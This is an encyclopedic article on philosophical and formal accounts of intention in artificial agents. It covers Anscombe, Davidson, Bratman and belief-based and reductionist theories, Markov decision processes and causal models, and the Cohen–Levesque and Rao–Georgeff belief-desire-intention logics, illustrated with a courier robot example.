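# Formal accounts of intention in artificial agents

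## What intention means and how agents are modelled

In the everyday sense, someone has an intention when they have settled on doing something, or when they do one thing for the sake of another. Formal accounts of intention in artificial agents try to define what it would take for a program or a robot to have one, in logic or mathematics exact enough that someone could check a particular machine against the definition. The need usually arises after a program has done something and people want to know whether it meant to. If an autonomous car hits a pedestrian, an investigator has to work out whether the car acted in order to cause the collision, whether its makers were careless, or whether it was an accident. Courts regularly make these distinctions about human conduct, and Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, expects them to help with harm from AI systems too. Cano Córdoba sets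 aside whether such systems are conscious or have free will, arguing that much of the theory of intention fits any agent that plans towards goals with limited resources.

Other concepts depend on intention. The traditional definition of a lie includes an intention to deceive, and manipulation and blame are hard to describe without referring to intent. Researchers have still tended to avoid the word. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) collect some examples in *The Reasons that Agents Act*: a paper on manipulation in which a system "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive", a definition of lying for language models (programs that produce text) that omits intent because nobody had defined it clearly for them, and a warning from the researcher Murray Shanahan against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to AI systems at all. There is no generally accepted definition of intention,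 for people or for machines.

### Three senses of the word

Part of the trouble is that "intention" covers several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates three of them with examples about writing the entry itself. The author intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, which is a future-directed intention, a standing plan to do something later. The author is also typing with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence. This is the intention with which an agent acts, meaning the aim of its action. Finally, the author is typing intentionally, which means on purpose rather than by accident or as a by-product of something else. Philosophers call this intentional action.

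The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opened *Intention* (1957) with these three uses of the word. She did not think the word was simply ambiguous. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts it with "bank", which has unrelated meanings, and says that the three uses of "intention" are clearly related and that a good account ought to explain how.

Still, they can occur separately. Someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book has a future-directed intention but has not acted on it. Someone who drums on a table for no particular reason is drumming intentionally, but without any further aim. The hardest case is a variant of one that Anscombe invented. A man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house learns that the water is poisonous. He goes on pumping because it is his job and he does not care what happens to the people inside.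 He foresees that they will be poisoned, but he is not pumping in order to poison them, so their poisoning is a side effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons them intentionally even though he never intended to. Anscombe seems to lean the other way. For her, an action is intentional when a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it, one that asks for the agent's reasons, and "I was only doing my job" is not the right sort of answer to "Why are you poisoning them?" She also asks whether a man can settle what his intentions are just by announcing them, which is a fair worry in this case.

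A formal definition therefore has to specify which sense of intention it covers. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, and explicitly distinguish it from intentional action and from intentions for the future. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use the word in a restricted sense, to mean the state of the world that an agent plans towards. When two definitions lead to different conclusions about the same machine, the first thing to check is whether they cover the same sense of the word.

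### Desire, prediction and aboutness

Intention is easily confused with related states, especially desire. Most philosophers accept that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in the thin sense that trying to get something shows that one wants it. But people can want things without intending them. A person can want fine weather tomorrow but cannot intend it, and a person with two job offers can want both jobs without having settled on either. Planning theories of intention start from this idea of being settled on something. The mathematical models below represent desires as numbers that rank outcomes. An agent does not necessarily intend an outcome with a high number, since the agent may have no way of affecting it.

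Intention also differs from prediction. The same sentence can express either, depending on what supports it. Speaks discusses Anscombe's example, "I am going to fail this exam". One student, asked why, answers that she has failed every other exam in the class. That is evidence that she will fail, so her sentence is a prediction. Another answers that he really wants to annoy his parents. That explains why failing attracts him but gives no evidence that he will fail, so his sentence expresses an intention. Speaks notes that the second student might also say "because I always do what I want", which looks like evidence. But it is evidence that he will fail only if he already intends to.

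The same gap exists with machines. An observer may calculate that a robot will very probably end up in the storeroom, but claiming that the robot intends to be there is a further step. Several of the later accounts differ over what could justify that step.

"Intentionality" differs from intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds to be about things, or to represent them. The word comes from the Latin *tendere* and suggests a mind aimed at an object like a bow at a target. The modern discussion of it goes back to Franz Brentano in the 1870s. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have intentionality, but someone can have a belief about dinosaurs without planning to do anything. In a robot's case, intentionality concerns whether its internal map is really about the building it drives through, while intention concerns whether it meant to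 hit the wall. In what follows, "intentional" always refers to intention.

### Plans in the code and plans nowhere

Computer scientists have taken up the question twice, first when they were designing programs that would need intentions to work well. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, sketched an agent whose plans limit how much further thinking it has to do, since an agent with finite time cannot weigh every option afresh. This work led to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that store beliefs, goals and adopted plans separately and act on the adopted plans. *Planning Agents*, an essay on these designs, names PRS, a system from 1987, as the first to be implemented. By the mid-1990s the approach was in or near practical use. Rao and Georgeff (1995) described OASIS, an air-traffic management system then being tested at Sydney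 airport.

With a program of this kind, finding out what it intends is not much of a puzzle. As Cano Córdoba and colleagues remark, one reads the intentions off the place in the code where they stand. (One can still ask whether the stored item deserves the name.)

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high total of reward, a score that the designer attaches to what happens. Training produces a rule for choosing actions, but no part of that rule is labelled as an intention. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) considers an even harder case, in which an observer cannot inspect the program or the reward and can see only some of the agent's actions and the state of its surroundings. People in that position tend to explain the agent's behaviour by what a human would have intended, which Gimenez-Abalos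 and colleagues think can be inaccurate and invites self-deception. They want numbers that someone can verify. That requires a mathematical description of the agent and its surroundings, and most of the work on trained systems uses the same few tools to provide one.

### States, policies and the chance of getting somewhere

The most common of these is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function that gives, for each state *s* and action *a*, the probability P(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that the next state will be *s′*. A state is one way the world can be, and it has to include everything the agent can use to decide what to do. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

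In a version of the car example with invented numbers, the car is approaching a crossing where a pedestrian is standing on the kerb. The car can brake, in which case it stops in time, or hold its speed. If it holds, the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.2; otherwise the car passes without a collision. If the pedestrian does step out, the car, now much closer, can again brake or hold. Braking then ends in a collision half the time, and holding always does.

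A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. Some definitions also let a policy choose among actions at random, with fixed probabilities, but the simple version is enough here. The car has three relevant policies: brake at once, hold and then brake if the pedestrian steps out, or hold throughout.

The states of interest here are the collisions. Each policy determines the probability that the car eventually enters one of them. This probability is 0 for braking at once, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for holding and then braking, and 0.2 for holding throughout. The lowest probability under any policy is therefore 0 and the highest is 0.2, so even a policy chosen to cause a collision would fail to do so four times out of five. In models with many thousands of states, software called a probabilistic model checker calculates these probabilities.

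Reaching probabilities leave out what an outcome is worth to the agent. For that the models use utility, a number for each outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome if the agent takes that action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · u(*o*), summed over the outcomes *o*.

For an agent that cares only about money and values every unit equally, a lottery ticket that costs 2 and pays 10 with probability 0.3 has an expected utility of 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so the agent should buy it. Reinforcement learning uses a similar quantity, the expected return, which is the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less.

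### Causes and interventions

Such probabilities describe how often an outcome follows an action, but they do not by themselves show how the outcomes are related, for example whether one helps to produce another. A causal model represents these relations as a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. Some of the variables take their values from outside the model.

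*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) models the trolley problem, for example, with two equations. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man instead. Let A be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever, O₁ be 1 if the five die, and O₂ be 1 if the one man dies, with each variable 0 otherwise. Then O₁ = 1 − A and O₂ = A.

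An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a fixed value and leaves every other equation unchanged. For example, setting O₂ to 0 is like having the man jump clear of the side track. The equation for the five stays the same, so the bystander can still save them by pulling the lever, and then nobody dies. By contrast, someone who only learns that O₂ is 0 in the original model can infer that the five are dead, because the man survives only if the lever was not pulled. Interventions let us ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. If the model also includes the agent's utilities, and the agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, they let us ask what the agent would have done.

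Ward and colleagues point out that such a model can describe either the world itself or the world as the agent believes it to be. The two differ when the agent has false beliefs, and the agent's intentions normally depend on what it believes.

### The courier robot

The same example illustrates all the definitions that follow. A courier robot has a parcel to deliver and three options. It can take the corridor, which gets the parcel delivered with probability 0.9 but is certain to scratch the floor. It can take the lift, which gets the parcel delivered with probability 0.6 and scratches nothing. Or it can wait, which results in no delivery and no scratch. The robot assigns a value of 10 to a delivery and −1 to a scratch. It has all these figures, and they are correct, so its model of the world is accurate.

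| Action | Probability of delivery | Probability of a scratch | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Lift | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the corridor.

As a Markov decision process, this example has one state in which the robot chooses a route and a few terminal states. As a causal model, it has variables for the route, delivery and the scratch. The scratch depends only on the route, while delivery depends on the route and chance. Neither appears in the equation for the other, so the scratch does not help the parcel arrive.

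Most people would probably say the robot intends the delivery but not the scratch, since the scratch lowers its score and doesn't help it deliver the parcel. But the robot predicted the scratch before it set off, and it chose the one route certain to cause it when it could have delivered the parcel without damaging the floor. The answer might also change, as it did for the man at the pump, if we ask whether the robot scratched the floor intentionally rather than whether it aimed to. Someone who watched a hundred trips down the corridor without knowing the robot's utilities would see a hundred scratches and about ninety deliveries.

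## What philosophers of action take an intention to be

An observer can record every scratch and delivery the courier robot makes and still be unsure what it intends. One natural explanation is that an intention is a state of mind that helps to produce the behaviour. Most philosophers of action now hold some version of this view, though they disagree about what kind of state it is. A minority, following Anscombe, doubt that it is a state at all.

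### Anscombe's question "Why?"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* traces the book *Intention* to Anscombe's opposition to President Truman. She thought his defenders had failed to understand the nature of his actions. By moving a hand, a person may be directing the deaths of other people, and may be doing both intentionally.

One action can have many true descriptions. A man working a pump is moving his arm, pumping water and doing his job, and perhaps also casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him. He makes only one set of movements, but he pumps intentionally and probably doesn't cast the shadow intentionally. Anscombe wanted to know under which descriptions an action is intentional.

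Anscombe's test is to ask "Why are you doing that?" If the man says "I didn't know I was", he has rejected the question, and his action is not intentional under that description. He also rejects it if he knows about the shadow only because he noticed it. Someone who knocks a cup off a table and says "I was startled" does answer a "Why?" question, but Anscombe classes the answer as a cause, not a reason for acting. The man accepts the question if he mentions something he wants to bring about, a motive such as curiosity, or a past injury he is avenging, or if he says "No particular reason".

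A bare list of such mixed answers would not explain much, but the answers often form a chain. In the version of the story where the man is a poisoner, he moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the household. Each answer gives an intention with which he does the previous thing, and the last gives an intention of the whole. But he cannot claim to be doing one thing in order to bring about another while admitting that the second won't happen if he does the first.

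The man also knows what he is doing without watching himself. Anscombe compares him to someone who directs a building project by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. If all goes well, the director knows what the workers are building because they are building what he ordered. A shopping list shows how this knowledge differs from ordinary observation. If the list says butter and the shopper comes home with margarine, he made the mistake in the shop, and rewriting the list would not fix it. If a detective following him writes down butter, the detective has to correct the record. An intention, like the shopper's list, sets a standard for what happens.

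On this account, the chain of reasons is an order in what the agent is doing, and he need not have run through it in his head. Calling his action intentional does not mean that something extra was present when he acted. Later followers have extended the idea to the future. Michael Thompson argues that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however faintly. People do say "Kieran is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before Kieran has done anything about it, and a man can be crossing the road even if a car hits him at the first step.

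The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases that are difficult for this extension. Someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route, but has already taken a wrong turn, is aiming at a result he can no longer achieve, and it seems that only a state of mind could direct his steps toward it. Someone who intends not to be hit by a car on the way home does not seem to have begun any particular action.

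### Davidson's causes

Donald Davidson agreed with Anscombe that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. In one of his examples, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The man performs a single action, and he has a reason for it under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the prowler". In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson analysed such a reason as a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. A pro attitude may be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim.

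Davidson then argued that the desire and belief together cause the action. A person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a clerk wants to please her manager and believes that working late would please him, but stays late tonight only because the trains have stopped. Her desire and belief fit what she does, but to say that they aren't why she stays, we seem to need the idea that they don't cause her to stay. Some of Davidson's opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. He replied that this doesn't explain what it means to act because of a reason.

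This theory is attractive because it explains intention using only the attitudes and beliefs that cause an action. On this view, "She stayed late with the intention of pleasing him" identifies the attitude and belief that caused her to stay.

The causal account of intentional action has a well-known problem. A man might intend to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention might make him so nervous that he shakes. His intention would have caused the movement he intended, but he would not have shaken intentionally. Davidson required the cause to work "in the right way" and eventually gave up hope of defining that way without circularity. Some philosophers regard the problem as hopeless. Others reply that the intention has to guide the movement as it unfolds, and they expect to find the same sort of guidance in processes that have nothing to do with intention.

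Davidson himself came to think that the theory had a different fault. In "Intending", Davidson (1978) considers someone who intends to build a squirrel house but never does anything with that aim. He calls this pure intending. As Speaks (2009) sets out the argument in *Davidson on pure intending*, some intentions never lead to any action, so we cannot analyse intentions in general as features of actions. And if such a state exists, it would be incredible if it played no part when people do act. Most actions take time, and someone halfway through one has much the same relation to the rest of it as he had to the whole before he began.

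Davidson proposed that an intention is an unconditional or "all-out" judgement that an action is desirable, made by someone whose beliefs do not rule out doing it. He treated a desire as a judgement that an action is good in some respect. Eating a cake, for example, is good in that it is sweet but bad in that it is unhealthy. He thought an intention could not be a desire, because people want to do many things they do not intend to do. Nor could it simply be a belief that one will act, because a reason for intending to do something need not be evidence that one will do it, as with the student who meant to fail his exam. Hossein Khani, in *Davidson on Pure Intending*, reads Davidson's proposal as giving up on reduction and treating intention as an irreducible state of the person.

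Bratman objected that we often have to choose between options we judge equally good. If an all-out judgement is that one option is better than every alternative, a traveller with two equally good trains cannot intend to take either. If it is only that no alternative is better, she can intend to take both, even though she knows they leave at the same time.

People who act against their own judgement are also a problem for Davidson's account. A smoker may conclude that he ought to quit, yet light another cigarette. Davidson answered that the smoker's conclusion is conditional on the considerations he has taken into account, while his all-out judgement favours smoking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few have been convinced. It seems possible to judge outright that one should quit and to keep smoking anyway.

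### Bratman's plans

Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, started from the future-directed intentions that Davidson had trouble explaining. He asked what an intention does rather than what it is made of, and answered that it settles the question of what to do, so that the agent can start working out how to do it.

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding in advance what to do. Thinking takes time, and the moment for action is often a bad time to do it. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Bratman and colleagues add that the world can change while an agent is still working out what to do. An agent that could think instantly and without effort would have much less use for plans.

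His own example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get from the hotel to the airport. He therefore has a problem to solve, and some options become worth considering that otherwise would not be. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he already plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before weighing its merits. That leaves a taxi and a bus, which he compares in the ordinary way, weighing speed and convenience against cost. When the time comes, the finished plan normally controls what he does.

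Two norms lie behind this. Consistency requires that an agent's plans fit with one another and with its beliefs, so that it could carry out all of them in the world as it takes the world to be. This is why the limousine drops out. Means-end coherence requires the agent to fill in its plans in time. It rules out the following combination:

- intending to bring about E,
- believing that E requires one to intend M now, and
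- not intending M.

Desires don't have to meet such requirements. A person can reasonably want to fly home on Sunday and also want to stay, or want to be in San Francisco without thinking about how to get there. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays, notes that he takes requirements like these to be part of what plans are. On that view, someone who never felt any need to meet them would not really be planning.

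Plans also have to last. Davidson compared an intention for the future to an interim report, which holds only as long as the agent's present view of the situation does. Bratman thinks this makes intentions too easy to abandon. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. If she stopped to think it over, she would prefer the quartet. But reconsidering has drawbacks, because she has already made other arrangements that depend on the theatre, such as where to meet a friend afterwards. If the quartet would be better by 3 units and the drawbacks of reconsidering come to 5, she does well to walk on, but if the quartet would be better by 10, she should stop and think.

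She can't make this calculation every time, because that would use up the time that plans are supposed to save. Bratman therefore assesses the habits that lead people to reconsider or not. If a habit serves someone well in the long run, it is reasonable for her not to reconsider when the habit stops her, even if reconsidering would have changed her mind. He restricts this defence to avoid recommending that people stick to a rule for its own sake. He conjectures that an unrestricted version may be more appropriate for artificial planners with limited resources.

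It is unclear what a plan adds to an agent's reasons. If deciding to do something always gave a person a new reason to do it, they could make a foolish act sensible just by deciding on it. Bratman denies that intentions are reasons of this ordinary kind, but his view runs into a problem when sticking to a plan is the worse choice. If the benefits of generally sticking to plans count in favour of sticking to this one, the plan has supplied a reason after all. If they don't, the theory seems to imply that it is rational to have a habit of acting irrationally.

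Bratman later replied that the norms apply to combinations of attitudes. A person who intends an end but won't take the necessary means is incoherent, but can fix this by giving up the end, so the intention alone gives no reason to take the means. He also came to argue that coherent planning matters because it is part of governing oneself. Philosophers still dispute whether this is enough, and some, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, have argued that there are no separate norms of coherence, only reasons for doing one thing or another.

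The theory also explains less about what people do on the spur of the moment. Someone who catches a ball thrown without warning catches it intentionally, but it is not obvious that any plan was involved. Bratman has allowed that people may act intentionally without having an intention. He also holds that someone who tries for two targets, knowing that she can hit only one, need not intend to hit either. Critics complain that this separates the three senses of "intention" that a theory ought to connect. That separation may be acceptable to a designer who mainly needs to know what a planning state does.

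### Intending as a kind of belief

Saying "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. The usual way to announce an intention, "I am going to do it", also looks like a statement of belief. Gilbert Harman, David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have all argued that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it, or that one is already doing it. Not every such belief is an intention, so each of them has to say what else an intention requires.

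In his later work, Harman identified an intention with a belief about one's own present or future action that can guide and motivate that action through practical thinking. Setiya defends a similar view. To explain where the motivating power comes from, Velleman proposed that people want to understand what they are doing, and therefore tend to do what they expect themselves to do. On this view, an intention is an expectation that makes itself come true in this way. Bratman objected that someone who expects to trip on the next step or mispronounce a word should then feel an equal pull towards doing so. Harman's definition avoids that result because it counts only beliefs that motivate through practical thinking, but it doesn't explain why some beliefs have that power.

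If the view is right, it would help to explain Bratman's norms. Anyone who intends two things that cannot both happen would have inconsistent beliefs, and we already know why inconsistent beliefs are a fault. Means-end coherence is harder to explain. A person who believes that he will reach the airport, and that he can do so only by taking a taxi, ought to conclude that he will take one. But merely believing this would satisfy logic, whereas the norm requires him to intend to take the taxi.

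The most common objection is that people intend things they do not expect to do. A forgetful man intends to post his bills on the way to work but, knowing himself, doesn't believe that he will. Davidson gives a similar example of a man who presses hard as he writes, intending to make ten carbon copies but unsure whether he is succeeding. Harman and Velleman answer that, strictly speaking, such people intend only to try. That seems doubtful for the man with the bills, who may forget even to try. Setiya suggests a weaker link between intention and belief, in which forming an intention makes a person more confident that he will act than he would otherwise be. This fits the examples better but gives up the simple rule that to intend is to believe.

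Another objection, from Paul Grice, is that if deciding to act means coming to believe that one will, then a decision is "a case of licensed wishful thinking", because people do not normally decide by collecting evidence about their future. Harman and Velleman reply that the belief is harmless if a person knows that forming it will help to make it true, since she then has evidence for it as soon as she forms it. But a person might be able to leap across a chasm if she believed she could, and have no evidence that she can. Her belief would also make itself true, yet it seems more like faith than an ordinary intention. Setiya responds that people are entitled to such beliefs by knowing how to do the thing in question.

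### Reducing intention to belief and desire

Other philosophers think that Davidson's original view was right and that belief and desire are enough. According to Tolvanen (2019), in *Intentions in tension*, they would have to explain human action using only those two concepts wherever we now use the concept of intention. Showing that intending involves beliefs and desires would not be sufficient, because nearly everyone already agrees that it does.

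Robert Audi proposed early on that to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it and to have a suitable desire that guides one towards it. But the belief and the desire might have nothing to do with each other, so Wayne Davis added that the person must believe he will act because he wants to. This is still not quite right, because an addict who is trying to stay clean may want the drug, and expect to take it because he knows how much he wants it, without having settled on taking it.

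That is also Bratman's main objection to reduction in general. Even a person's strongest desire does not commit her to anything. She can want a job abroad more than she wants to stay and still regard the question of whether to go as open.

The more recent accounts try to build the commitment out of further desires, or out of a richer idea of what a desire is. They are usually called Humean, after David Hume, who thought that desire moves people to act and belief only guides them. Michael Ridge's 1998 account uses what Tolvanen calls a thin conception of desire, on which a desire is roughly a tendency to act. Ridge combines a predominant desire to do something with a desire not to deliberate about it any further. This gives the reductionist a version of Bratman's resistance to reconsideration, but it may not be enough. The woman with the job offer might also want very much to stop thinking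 about it for the weekend and still not have decided.

Neil Sinhababu (2013) instead takes an intention to be a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it. On his view, besides motivating action, desires direct attention and affect what people find pleasant to think about. He argues that this can explain why people usually know what they are doing and why they tend to stop deliberating once they have formed an intention. It can also explain the exceptions, which is harder for a theory that makes these features part of the definition of intention.

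It is difficult to say which side is right. If a cluster of desires and beliefs leads an agent to work out means to its end, rule out conflicting options and resist reconsideration, it meets all of Bratman's requirements for an intention. Bratman could then call the cluster an intention, and the reductionist could reply that an intention is therefore just a cluster of desires and beliefs. The accounts differ more sharply over agents that have the beliefs and desires but no settled plan, such as the courier robot.

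### What each account would require of a machine

None of these philosophers was writing a specification for a robot, so the requirements below are a translation of their theories.

- For Bratman, the machine needs a state with a role in planning. The courier robot, as described so far, compares three numbers and moves, so it has no future-directed intention. Suppose it instead stored a plan to deliver the parcel at three o'clock. It would then have to arrange for someone to open the corridor door, turn down jobs that would put it elsewhere at three, and mostly leave the question closed in the meantime. The scratch would play no such role. If someone laid a carpet in the corridor, the robot would not look for another way to damage the floor.
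- Davidson's early theory requires a causal history. The value that the robot places on delivery, together with its estimate that the corridor will probably achieve it, must be what sends it down the corridor, and in the right way. A robot that rolled down the same corridor because its steering had jammed would leave the same scratch without intending anything. His later theory also needs something like an overall verdict. The corridor's score of 8 against the lift's 6 might serve, but two corridors that both scored 8 would bring back the traveller with her two trains.
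- Anscombe would want the machine to know what it is doing, and why, without finding out by observation. A robot that consulted its own movement log and reported "I seem to be delivering a parcel" would be in the detective's position. Harman, Velleman and Setiya need a belief about the action that helps to bring the action about. A confident prediction is not sufficient for that, since the robot is certain of the scratch and only 90 per cent sure of the delivery.
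- Ridge and Sinhababu ask for the least new machinery, because beliefs and desires are all they use. If the robot's probabilities count as beliefs and its utilities as desires, it already has most of what it needs to intend the delivery, and it has no desire for the scratch. Ridge would still look for something that corresponds to wanting the question closed. Whether numbers in a program are beliefs and desires at all is a separate dispute, in which Daniel Dennett takes the generous side.

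## Intention as commitment in belief-desire-intention systems

Bratman described how plans help an agent that has little time to think, and a program can use plans this way whatever else it lacks. Cohen and Levesque (1990) formalized his description in logic in *Intention is choice with commitment*. They wanted principles that could specify artificial agents and also approximate a theory of human action. Much of their theory concerns when an agent may drop a goal.

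### Building intention out of belief and goal

Cohen and Levesque's logic uses possible worlds, each of which is one complete course of events with a single past and a single future. At any moment the agent thinks it might be in any of many worlds, and it believes whatever is true in all of them. It chooses some of these worlds over the rest, and its goals are whatever is true in all the chosen ones. For example, when a courier robot is about to set off, the parcel arrives in only some of the worlds the robot thinks possible but in every world it has chosen, so delivery is a goal.

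Because the agent chooses only among worlds it thinks possible, it cannot have a goal that it believes to be impossible. But everything the agent expects to happen anyway also counts as a goal. If the robot is certain that the building will close at six, it does so in every chosen world. Having a goal in this sense requires much less than intending something, and Cohen and Levesque add further conditions in stages.

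They begin with an achievement goal, a goal to bring about something that is not yet the case:

A-GOAL(p) ≡ GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEL(¬p)

LATER(p) means that p is false now but will be true at some point. So the agent believes that p is false, and p becomes true later in all the worlds it has chosen. Commitment comes in with the persistent goal:

P-GOAL(p) ≡ A-GOAL(p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

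Here □¬p means that p will never be true. The new condition is that before the agent drops the goal, it must come to believe either that p is true or that p never will be. A robot with a persistent goal of delivering a parcel can't drop that goal just because a better job has come in. Cohen and Levesque also allow a weaker commitment, which the agent may drop when its reason for adopting the goal no longer holds, for example because the customer has cancelled the order.

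An intention is then a persistent goal about what the agent itself does. For an action *a*, the definition is:

INTEND₁(a) ≡ P-GOAL(DONE(BEL(HAPPENS(a))?; a))

The question mark denotes a test, and the semicolon means "and then". The agent is committed to having done *a* immediately after believing that it was about to do *a*. The belief condition excludes accidents, such as rolling into the corridor without realizing it because the steering has jammed.

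The definition for outcomes is longer, because an agent can intend an outcome before it has worked out how to reach it:

INTEND₂(p) ≡ P-GOAL(∃e DONE([BEL(∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?)) ∧ ¬GOAL(¬HAPPENS(e; p?))]?; e; p?))

The agent is committed to having brought about *p* by some sequence of its own actions, *e*. Just before starting, it must have believed that some sequence or other was about to lead to *p*. It must also have accepted that *e* might be that sequence, meaning that *e* leads to *p* in at least one of its chosen worlds.

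The last condition deals with a case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle, and on the way to the uncle's house he becomes so agitated that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew has killed his uncle, but by this definition he hasn't carried out his intention, because running over a pedestrian was not a way of killing him in any world the nephew had chosen. When he learns who the pedestrian was, he presumably gives up the intention because it has become impossible rather than because he has achieved it.

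Belief in this logic is all or nothing, so the courier robot fits it slightly awkwardly. The robot gives the corridor route a 0.9 chance of success, so the parcel fails to arrive in some of the worlds the robot considers possible, and strictly speaking it never believes that it is about to deliver the parcel. One can count 0.9 as belief or use a version of the logic with degrees of belief, but the original definition does not specify a cut-off.

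### Singh's counterexamples

The computer scientist Munindar Singh published the best-known criticism of this definition in 1992. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) goes through Singh's objections and tries to repair the theory.

Singh objects to a theorem that Cohen and Levesque had proved, by which persistent goals come true under certain conditions. He supposes that he has a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. He also supposes that he never comes to believe that Kohl won't get there, and that he is never wrong when he believes that Kohl is there. Cohen and Levesque assume that nobody keeps an achievement goal forever, so Singh must eventually drop this one. He can drop it only after coming to believe that Kohl is on the summit or that Kohl never will be. Since he never believes the second, he must at some point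 believe the first, and since he is never wrong about this, Kohl must be on the summit. The theorem therefore implies that Kohl will get there even if nobody does anything to bring it about.

The proof is valid, but it assumes that every such goal eventually lapses. This is plausible of people, but here it implies that the world will turn out as the agent intends. Creel drops this assumption. In the revised theory, an agent that is committed to an outcome, and does not give up on it as impossible, must at some point form a plan and act on it. The outcome follows only if the agent is right that the plan will work.

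Another objection is that an agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row. It can have a persistent goal only for something it believes false, and an agent that has just swung an axe at a tree correctly believes it has done so. Creel answers that agents intend actions for the sake of results. The woodcutter intends a swing that leaves the trunk thinner than it is now, which hasn't happened yet. This answer seems right for any agent with a plan. It works less well for an agent that simply reacts to what it senses and might want exactly the same result repeatedly, but Creel thinks nobody needs a logic of intention to design such an agent.

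Singh's third case is perhaps the most damaging because it is ordinary. Someone running a cafeteria has one order for tea and one for coffee, and both jobs start with picking up a cup. He picks one up before deciding which drink to put in it, since that may depend on which pot is ready or who is standing in the way. Cohen and Levesque's definition requires him to have believed, before he started, either that he was about to do the whole sequence of cup, coffee and table, or that he was about to do the whole sequence of cup, tea and table. He believed neither, so under the definition, whichever drink he serves, he hasn't served it as he intended.

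Creel replies that the man with the cup could still have been committed to serving each drink at some later time, and that the case shows a need for two notions of intention. A weak intention is a commitment to personally bring something about, with or without a worked-out plan. A strong intention adds the belief that a particular course of action is about to achieve it. The man has two weak intentions, and one becomes strong when he reaches for a pot.

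The repair creates two new problems. Chisholm's nephew fulfils his weak intention, because it requires only that he bring about the death. A strong intention requires the agent to foresee no way of failing, so the courier robot, which foresees failure one time in ten, cannot have one.

### Intention as a basic attitude

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, gave intention its own operator in the logic, on a par with belief and goal, instead of defining it in other terms. They took Bratman to have shown that intention doesn't reduce to belief and desire.

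They also redefined a world as a tree with one past and many futures, whose branches include the different things the agent could do next. This separates what the agent doesn't know from what it can choose. Suppose the courier robot doesn't know whether the corridor door is locked. It then thinks two worlds are possible, one with the door locked and one with it open, and each has branches for taking the corridor, taking the lift and waiting. Pruning each belief tree to the futures the robot wants gives its goals, and pruning it again to the futures it has committed itself to trying for gives its intentions. Branches can also end in failure, so the robot can try the corridor and not get through.

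In this logic, something is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch from the current point and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them. An agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome is one of its goals and it believes the outcome is optional. It need not believe that it will succeed, so the courier robot can have an intention despite its one in ten chance of failure. Under other axioms, an agent that intends a basic action now will attempt it, and an agent knows what it intends and eventually gives up each intention. Rao and Georgeff also arranged the worlds so that an agent need not intend the side effects it foresees.

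Nothing so far says how long an intention lasts. Cohen and Levesque had put persistence into the definition. Rao and Georgeff put it into separate axioms about how intentions change, so that one can describe agents that are more or less stubborn without changing what it means to intend something. For blind commitment, the axiom is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) ⊃ inevitable(INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p))

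The symbol ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". Under the strictest kind of commitment, an agent that intends p to come about keeps that intention until it believes p. A single-minded agent may also drop the intention when it no longer believes that p is an option, and an open-minded agent may also drop it when it no longer has p as a goal.

| Commitment | The corridor is blocked but the lift works | Corridor and lift are both out of order | The customer cancels |
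|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Keeps the intention to deliver | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | Keeps it | May drop it | Keeps it |
| Open-minded | Keeps it | May drop it | May drop it |

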